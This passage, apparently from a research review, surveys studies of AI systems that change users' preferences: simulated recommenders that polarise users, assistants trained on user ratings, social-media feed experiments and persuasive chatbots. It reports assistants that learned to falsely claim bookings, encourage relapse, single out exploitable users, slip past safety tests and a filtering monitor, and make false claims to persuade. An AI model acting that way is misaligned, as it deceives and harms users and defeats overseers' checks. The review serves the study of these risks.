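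Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a common way of tuning a learning system automatically. The loop trains many copies, compares their scores at intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. No copy took future rewards into account, but a copy that had happened to cooperate was receiving the benefit when the loop compared scores, so the loop kept and duplicated it. Even without an outer loop, a standard learning method that ignored future rewards cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five.

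They found a similar pattern in a simulated news site. Showing a user an article always increased her interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender's goal was to predict clicks accurately. With the outer loop it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted sooner, faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and usually ended up as a single type of user. This change in the mix raises accuracy without changing any user's interests. If the average user of a real platform becomes more extreme, the platform may have changed what its moderate users want, or those users may have left.

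Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* describes a recommender that learned a more elaborate strategy. Evans and Kasirzadeh had it recommend 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and rewarded it for clicks. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Based on research on social media, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make a partisan more likely to click on posts from her own.

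The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of its turns with left-wing users finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It then showed them mostly left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the same with right-wing users, but with left-wing and right-wing posts swapped. It showed centrists, whom it had no way to polarise, posts that suited them from the start.

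The arithmetic is similar to Bob's. The recommender gives up 0.3 expected clicks each time it shows the strongly left-wing user a right-wing post. If seven such posts raised her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40 percent to the simulation's ceiling of 75 percent, the recommender would lose about 2 clicks and gain about 5 over the last 15 posts. In practice the advantage was small, since a crude policy that recommended at random for ten turns, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Repeated training still kept producing the polarising policy, so a system may learn to polarise people even when the platform has little to gain from it.

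### Predicting and penalising changes in preference

In both experiments the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. A platform would have to learn that rule from its own records, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do so. The difficulty is that the records contain what people saw and chose but never their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to guess a user's next preferences from her history, and combine the guess with an assumption about how people choose:

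P(she picks item x) ∝ (share of x among the items on offer) × e^(β × value of x to her)

β measures how consistently the user picks what she values. When the predicted choice is wrong, training corrects the network's estimate of her preferences. The trained network can forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender offers items to the simulated user, the network predicts her choice, the choice is added to her history, and the process repeats.

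A forecast that people will change doesn't settle whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead list a few "safe shifts", which the designer trusts to be unproblematic. They use two. In the first, the user keeps her starting preferences. In the second, she changes "naturally", which they approximate by showing her random items. They then measure how far a recommender takes her from a safe shift:

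D = Σ E[value of x_t under u_t − value of x_t under u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item she picks at step t, u_t is her preferences at that step, and u_t^safe is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. D is large when her choices suit her actual preferences but not the ones she would have had under the safe shift.

To penalise such changes, they train the recommender on the sum of three equally weighted scores: the value of the user's choices according to her current preferences, her starting preferences and her natural preferences. The table gives the totals for recommenders trained and judged on the simulated users' true preferences.

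| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over the long term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner got the most engagement, but it did so by steering users to tastes that their original selves would have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this steering and reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, and engagement was only about 8 percent lower than with the one-step planner, but few companies would consider a 30 percent loss slight. For recommenders trained on the learned user model instead of the true users, the penalty reduced engagement by 14 percent, from 6.40 to 5.48.

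The learned model overestimated the unpenalised long-term planner, valuing its recommendations at 2.05 by users' natural preferences when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised planner higher, so it could be used to choose between the two but not to certify that either is harmless. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded. They made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, as in Russell's argument, and a long-term planner moved users toward those tastes. The incentive to manipulate may be weaker on a real platform. The penalty would also block some changes that users would welcome.

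### Assistants trained on simulated approval

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing items, an assistant can write whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train assistants directly on users' ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training in 2025. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the assistant on these examples, and repeated the process with the new version.

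They built four kinds of scenario, with about 128,000 different opening situations:

- In the therapy scenario, the user describes a harmful habit and wants permission to continue.
- In the booking scenario, the user asks for a table or a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the assistant can see the error.
- In the advice scenario, the user is undecided about doing something risky, such as skipping essential medication. If he does it, he has a good experience and comes back pleased.
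- In the politics scenario, the user asks for the assistant's opinion in words that reveal his own.

At first the assistant behaved well, apart from some bad advice in the third scenario. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme.

| Scenario | Average rating before training | Average rating after training | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
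| Therapy | 4.3 | 8.6 | Praise and encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 | Report a successful booking that it had not made |
| Advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | Leave out the dangers and encourage the risk |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 | Agree emphatically, even with support for political violence |

In one therapy conversation, a chef recovering from heroin addiction was expecting a food critic that evening, and the trained assistant told him that a small dose was a great idea. Judged by its ratings alone, the assistant would have seemed much more helpful than before training.

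Some of these habits carried over to tasks outside the training. An assistant trained only on the advice scenario also lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating there was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with three versions of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. Problematic behaviour increased in all three, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

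### How the assistant singled out 2 percent of users

Most people with an addiction would not reward a therapist for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy scenario. Exploitable users gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged their harmful habits, and the others gave high ratings for honest help. The assistant also saw a short profile of each user, like the notes some commercial assistants keep about their customers. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits while treating everyone else properly.

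In one comparison, a restaurant owner named Mateo asked for help because his temper was driving away his staff and his wife. The assistant helped him look for the causes of his anger when his profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout at his staff and wife more when the profile described him as believing a chatbot's advice is infallible.

The assistant learned to distinguish the two groups because doing so earned higher ratings. An assistant trained only on exploitable users earned 8.6 from them but 1.4 from ordinary users. In a population with 2 percent exploitable users, that assistant would average about 1.6, the original assistant 6.7, and the one that learned to tell the groups apart 7.1. Almost all of the last assistant's gain over the original came from ordinary users. Exploiting the 2 percent added only about 0.04 of a point to the average, so a developer watching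 overall satisfaction would not notice it.

The profiles made the task easy because some of them almost explicitly described the user as gullible. Williams and colleagues then tried subtler cues, with half of the users exploitable. The assistant learned just as readily when the only clue in the profile was whether the user liked red or blue. Without profiles, and with identical opening messages from both groups, it used the users' second message to tell them apart, though less reliably. About 75 percent of its conversations with exploitable users were then harmful, as were about 20 percent of those with the others.

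### Why standard tests missed the harm

Developers commonly test for sycophancy by asking a quiz question and suggesting a wrong answer, or by asking for comments on a poem that the user claims to love. They test for toxicity by having the model complete unfinished sentences. Williams and colleagues ran tests of both kinds on their assistants. The assistant that had learned to target 2 percent of users scored 0.13 and 0.30 on two sycophancy tests and 0.10 on a toxicity test, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 for the original model. Lower scores are better, so by these measures training had made the assistant very slightly safer.

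The test questions contained no sign that the user was exploitable, so the assistant answered as it would have answered anyone else. Some assistants trained entirely on exploitable users did score worse, but the changes were small considering how they behaved in their own scenarios.

An AI judge that read the training conversations could recognise the blatant cases in therapy and politics. It often missed the subtler ones in booking and advice, and only the developer has those conversations. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they occasionally described a strategy for manipulating the user, but far more often they argued that the harmful reply was good for the user. A monitor looking for admissions of bad intent would therefore have found few.

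### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of human comparisons between harmful and harmless replies. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. They did improve the test results, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the remedy had worked. A therapy assistant trained with the safety examples scored 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity, clearly better than the original model, but it still encouraged harmful habits.

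The other remedy was a veto, in which a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each round of training and removed those where the assistant had behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with written principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every scenario.

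Vetoing harmful conversations failed for two reasons. In booking and advice, the veto model missed subtle manipulation, even though in booking it could see the error message and had been told explicitly that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful after training only on borderline replies that the veto model had judged acceptable. If slightly indulgent replies consistently earn better ratings than slightly firmer ones, a model can learn to be indulgent in general and go well beyond anything in its examples.

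In the booking scenario, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming to have made bookings when it hadn't, which users would eventually have discovered. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, so that they had no reason to complain when they didn't get tickets. One user wanted two tickets to *Swan Lake* for himself and his mother and had mentioned that he might find it slow. The ticket system was down, but the assistant didn't tell him. It agreed that the ballet's pace might not suit him and suggested looking at livelier performances.

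### Gaming a rating and changing a preference

The assistants mostly learned to get better ratings without changing the user, which Williams and colleagues call "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing the user's preferences or values, and don't think it describes their results.

The chef already wanted permission to relapse, so the assistant could please him without changing what he wanted. The user in the restaurant scenario came to believe he had a reservation when he didn't, but he still wanted the same table and would be angry when he arrived. The politics scenario ended after one reply, so the user's opinions had no time to change.

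The advice scenario comes closer to preference change, because an undecided user made a choice under the assistant's influence and was glad afterwards. But his gladness was scripted, and the conversation lasted only two turns. The *Swan Lake* case comes closest, because the assistant tried to weaken the user's wish for tickets after the veto made lying a less successful way to satisfy it. But nobody measured whether the simulated user wanted the tickets less, or whether any change would have lasted a week.

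A developer can remove the reward for a false booking by collecting the rating after the meal instead of before it, but later ratings would not expose a lasting change of preference like Alice's.

### Models that compete for an audience

Companies and political campaigns also train models on approval, but to win customers or voters from a rival. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this competition with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages, and in some versions also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used another AI model to check the results for deception and other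 harms.

The trained models won more often, but in nine of ten combinations of model and harm, the harm also became more common in their messages. This happened even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. In the most striking case, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 percent of contests against those of its untrained version, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. One post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in Qwen's campaign statements rose from about 27 to 30 percent.

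El and Zou report most of these changes as relative increases, which makes small changes look large. For example, misleading sales pitches rose by 57 percent, from about 9 to 14 in a thousand. In one exception, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, with disinformation falling from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

The results also changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. Populism and misleading sales claims increased again. On average, however, disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. If changing how the audience is described can remove an effect, the simulation is a poor guide to the size of that effect among real people.

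One result carried over to real people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56 percent, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. The simulation therefore predicted which pitches people would like. The human test did not measure whether the pitches changed anyone's taste in electronics, because each participant only chose between two descriptions of the same product.

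### From simulated users to real ones

These experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce AI systems that find and exploit chances to influence users, without anyone instructing them to. They can't show how often real users give systems that chance. The 2 percent figure was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many people are exploitable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic, since real booking tools usually work and skipping medication often ends badly. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of users would reward harmful replies. It seems likely that such a minority exists, but the number of people at risk also depends on how well an assistant can identify them and how heavily a developer relies on their ratings.

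Williams and colleagues did not test their assistants on real people, which would have been expensive and, in scenarios about addiction, hard to justify ethically. They instead cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. Training on the evaluators' judgments taught models to convince them that wrong answers were right. This is evidence that models can learn to exploit real people's ratings, although it again concerns what people believed and not what they wanted.

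Slow influence is even harder to study this way. The formal models suggest that a system with a long horizon has the most to gain from changing people, so Williams and colleagues also trained assistants on conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and the assistants were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, the clearest demonstrations of a system cultivating a preference to benefit from it later come from the simulated recommenders, whose users changed according to rules the experimenters wrote.

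## Field experiments on social media and video feeds

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To find out whether a feed has changed people, researchers have to compare them with similar people who used a different feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. Without X's involvement, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed the survey.

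About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched to the algorithmic feed while the rest stayed with the chronological one. Everyone else had been using the algorithmic feed, the default on X, and about half of them switched to the chronological feed. The first group shows what happens when the algorithm is turned on, and the second what happens when it is turned off.

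| Outcome (percent) | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
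| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. A combined index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) in the conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome, and a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

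Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. None of the political attitudes changed significantly, and the estimated effect on the combined index was 0.02 standard deviations.

The switch-on result comes from 1,206 people and the switch-off result from 3,759, so the switch-on estimate is less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations for the combined index. The true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. It also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to test this reliably. The difference in sample size can't explain the asymmetry, because the larger group showed no effect.

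### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from political activists 27 percent more often and posts from news organisations 58 percent less often. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common and liberal posts 3 percent more common. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. If they later turn the algorithm off, their chronological feed will show them everything those activists post.

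The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that opinions moved. Only 556 of the 1,206 people in the switch-on comparison provided usable data on the accounts they followed. Those who had switched were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also an estimated 9 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5.

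The table fits the explanation quite well. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people who had switched to it held much the same views as those who had used it all along. But those who started on the chronological feed were older and better educated, used X more for news, and had changed a default setting. Adjusting for the measured differences did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have influenced both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a new one.

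A press summary, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), describes the effects as lasting after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment didn't test that directly, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. If the proposed mechanism is right, the exposure may be what lasts, and a person may keep the opinions only for as long as she goes on reading the same activists. Researchers could find out by removing the new accounts from some users' follow lists and surveying those users a few months later.

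Four academics commented on the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All thought it rigorous, but some were cautious about generalising from it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argued that the rightward shift may be a by-product of an algorithm that promotes whatever engages people. In his view, that happened to be conservative content in America in 2023, and the same objective might push opinion the other way in another country. Celia Díaz Catalán, of the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period, and that X keeps changing the algorithm.

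### The null results from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Before the X experiment, the evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, published by Andrew Guess and others in 2023, users saw a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for up to three months. They saw quite different posts and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on attitudes either. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, hoped the chronological-feed result would be "the nail in the coffin" of what he considered the wrong criticisms of algorithms.

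Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that echo chambers make people more extreme. For three months they reduced the share of posts people saw from politically similar friends, pages and groups from 54 to 36 percent. They then compared 23,377 users on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They detected no effect on any measure and could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more. The shift on X was that size, so the Facebook study did not find a null result simply because it was too small.

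Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of effect. Political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people get information from many other places. Opinions are hard to change during a heated election. Adding like-minded posts may also inflame people more than removing them calms people, but the researchers chose not to add any for ethical reasons.

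A more general difficulty is that these experiments took away or weakened something people had already been using, often for years. If an algorithm had already changed people in lasting ways, switching it off wouldn't undo those changes, just as closing a school doesn't make its former pupils forget how to read. We should therefore expect a null result both if the algorithm had lasting effects and if it never changed people at all.

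In the X experiment, switching the algorithmic feed off had no detectable effect, but switching it on did. This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had changed its users before 2020, because Facebook carried less politics than X and its algorithm may have had no consistent slant to pass on. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently. That is little help if a feed can have most of its effect within seven weeks, since even the newer users would already have used it for that long. A direct test would assign people to feeds at random when they first join.

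Research on YouTube has mostly failed to support the "rabbit hole" claim that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extreme videos. Viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recount in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A 2024 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and others used automated accounts to estimate what the recommender itself contributes, and Gauthier and colleagues count it among several that found little evidence of filter bubbles. But automated accounts have no opinions, so they can only show what a recommender offers. Liu and others published experiments in 2025 that exposed people to filter-bubble recommendations and found limited effects on polarisation. The school objection doesn't apply to these experiments, because they added slanted recommendations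 instead of removing them. Their weakness is that the exposure was brief and took place on a simulated platform.

### Reordering hostile posts

Researchers can also leave a platform's algorithm running and reorder the posts it selects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with a browser extension for 1,256 users of X in the weeks before the 2024 election. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party higher in some users' feeds and lower in others'. Moving the posts down raised users' ratings of the other party by 2.1 points on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

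In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 s.d. and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on the same scale. People rated the other party more warmly and their own less warmly.

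The effect is small. Stray and colleagues compare it with the long-run trend in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year, so the new feeds reversed roughly two and a half years of widening. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed for everybody, since their extension worked only on desktop computers. However, the result was only just statistically significant. The feeds made no significant difference to news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

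The two re-ranking experiments changed hostility between parties, whereas X's own algorithm did not change it in 2023. The most likely reason is that researchers designed the experimental feeds to change it. The experiments show the effects of deliberate influence rather than what a platform does by default.

The alternative feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. If outsiders with a browser extension could increase the time people spent on X, its own algorithm was not maximising that time. An algorithm that misses such gains is unlikely to have perfected a slow strategy of changing users' tastes so that they spend more time on the platform, although it might have learned a crude one.

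None of these experiments could change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect, because people learn from the ranking which posts spread, and this gradually changes what there is to read. If everyone on a platform has learned to write for the algorithm, a chronological feed still consists of posts written for it, so comparing that feed with the algorithmic one would understate the algorithm's effect.

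### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated wishes, post by post. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. Political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed far more anger (0.75 s.d.) than political tweets in the chronological set. Across all the tweets, the algorithm's choices contained more hostility to the other party (0.24 s.d.) and left readers feeling worse about that party (0.17 s.d.).

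When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, the users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological set by 0.18 standard deviations. So the algorithm's choice of political tweets did not simply reflect what users said they wanted.

Even combined with the X experiment, this result does not show that engagement ranking makes people hate the other party. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet, and annoyance at a tweet may fade. In an experiment a few months later, Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility after seven weeks on an algorithmic feed.

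Ranking by what people say they want has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that user had rated highest, the feeds were less angry and less partisan, mostly because this removed tweets by the other side. The new feeds contained less hostility towards the user's own party but about as much towards the other party.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier. Each user rated 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers used a language model to detect those values in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted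 tended to go against the users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was much greater for Democrats than for Republicans.

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less closely, and Democrats tended slightly to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. When ranking posts, X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suspect that arguing with a disliked post leads X to show the user more posts like it, but they have not yet tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

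Tastes can also persist when a feed changes. The Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to the ones that remained. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found something similar on a platform it calls TipTop, where an experiment replaced some users' personalised posts with random ones. These users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts over a month, but their engagement with toxic posts fell by less, and they went looking for the content they wanted.

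In a poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, while the heaviest users of social media preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 percent. We can't tell from a poll whether heavy use leads people to like the algorithm or people who like it use social media more.

### Opinions, values and users who are easier to satisfy

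Algorithms certainly change what people see, and this effect appeared in every experiment that measured it. The X experiment adds good evidence that a feed can also change opinions on current events. Some of these opinions count as preferences, since putting immigration above other issues is a ranking of options. Others, such as the view that prosecutors should leave Trump alone, mix beliefs with preferences, and the survey doesn't show how much of each is involved.

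Nobody has measured a change in lasting values. The closest measure in these experiments is party loyalty, which tends to be stable for years, and it didn't change in the X experiment. Seven weeks is enough to change someone's opinion of Zelensky, but probably too short to change the values behind that opinion. Epstein and colleagues measured values themselves, but only to compare them with the feed at the time. To learn whether a feed changes how much someone cares about tradition or other people's welfare, researchers would have to assign feeds at random and ask the same questions again years later.

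No study has shown a platform shifting people's tastes because the changed users are easier to satisfy, as the formal argument about training incentives predicts. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed engaged more, by 0.14 standard deviations, but this could happen without any change in the users if the algorithm found them livelier posts. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological one. A researcher could test whether the users themselves had become easier to engage by showing both groups the same posts at the end of the experiment and counting their reactions.

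Even if the switched users reacted more, the algorithm might have changed them by accident. To rule that out, someone would have to compare two versions of a recommender on real users, one trained only on the next click and the other on months of use, and see whether the second moved people further towards tastes that benefit the platform. Only a platform, or researchers working with one, could run that experiment.

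## Experiments with assistants instructed to persuade

An assistant can argue with someone, answer her objections and try again. To measure how much such conversations change people's views, researchers instruct an assistant to persuade people of something, then compare them with people who talked about another subject. Because the assistant is told to persuade, these experiments measure what it can do on request and don't show what it does by default.

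### Arguing about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Across more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, the versions of the models tested moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

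Hackenburg and colleagues also questioned some participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points, which is still a lot to keep from one short conversation.

Voters moved less when the subject was a presidential candidate. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and others had people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The 2,306 participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), puts the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, with about a third of it left after a month. The effect was nearly three times as strong in Canada, according to Science in Poland, and it reached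 double digits in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

One explanation is that people had heard about Trump for years and had thought much less about psychedelics. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways too. If it's right, a person's deepest commitments should be even harder to change in one conversation.

Newer models remain persuasive on issues that people have thought little about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested single conversations about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Claude Sonnet 5 moved people 0.82 standard deviations away from their original position, and DeepSeek V3.2 moved them 0.56. In a separate sample of 1,406 people, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions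 0.36 standard deviations, enough to change support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. They measured these effects straight after the conversation. The effect was far smaller when a chatbot raised the subject covertly during weeks of ordinary use.

### What makes an assistant persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight strategies. The most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The models were generally more persuasive in conditions where they made more checkable claims.

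Knowing about the listener helped much less. Giving the models people's initial opinions, or training them on personal data, added only 0.4 points on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader. They found no clear gain from interaction either, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Their study was much larger, so it probably deserves more weight on this point.

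Later training mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn the system generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to change it most.

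The score here is how much the person changes, which is about as direct as an incentive to influence people can be. This incentive added 2.3 points for two openly available Llama models but only about 0.6 for commercial models. The smaller Llama model rose from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need the resources of a leading laboratory.

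The factual claims that persuaded people were often wrong. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to argue with information. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Lin and others told their chatbots to stay truthful, but in all three countries where they ran election experiments, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims than those supporting the candidates' rivals.

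When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to be what persuades people. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

### Getting people to act

Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and give their name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

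In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, mainly among people who had not previously supported the cause. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

Arguing with information was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. It added 16.2 points to signing, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they could easily have missed a moderate one because they could compare only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 strategies in the other. Still, a campaign that counted only signatures might think it had changed people's minds when it had mostly mobilised its supporters.

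### Suggestions inside one's own sentences

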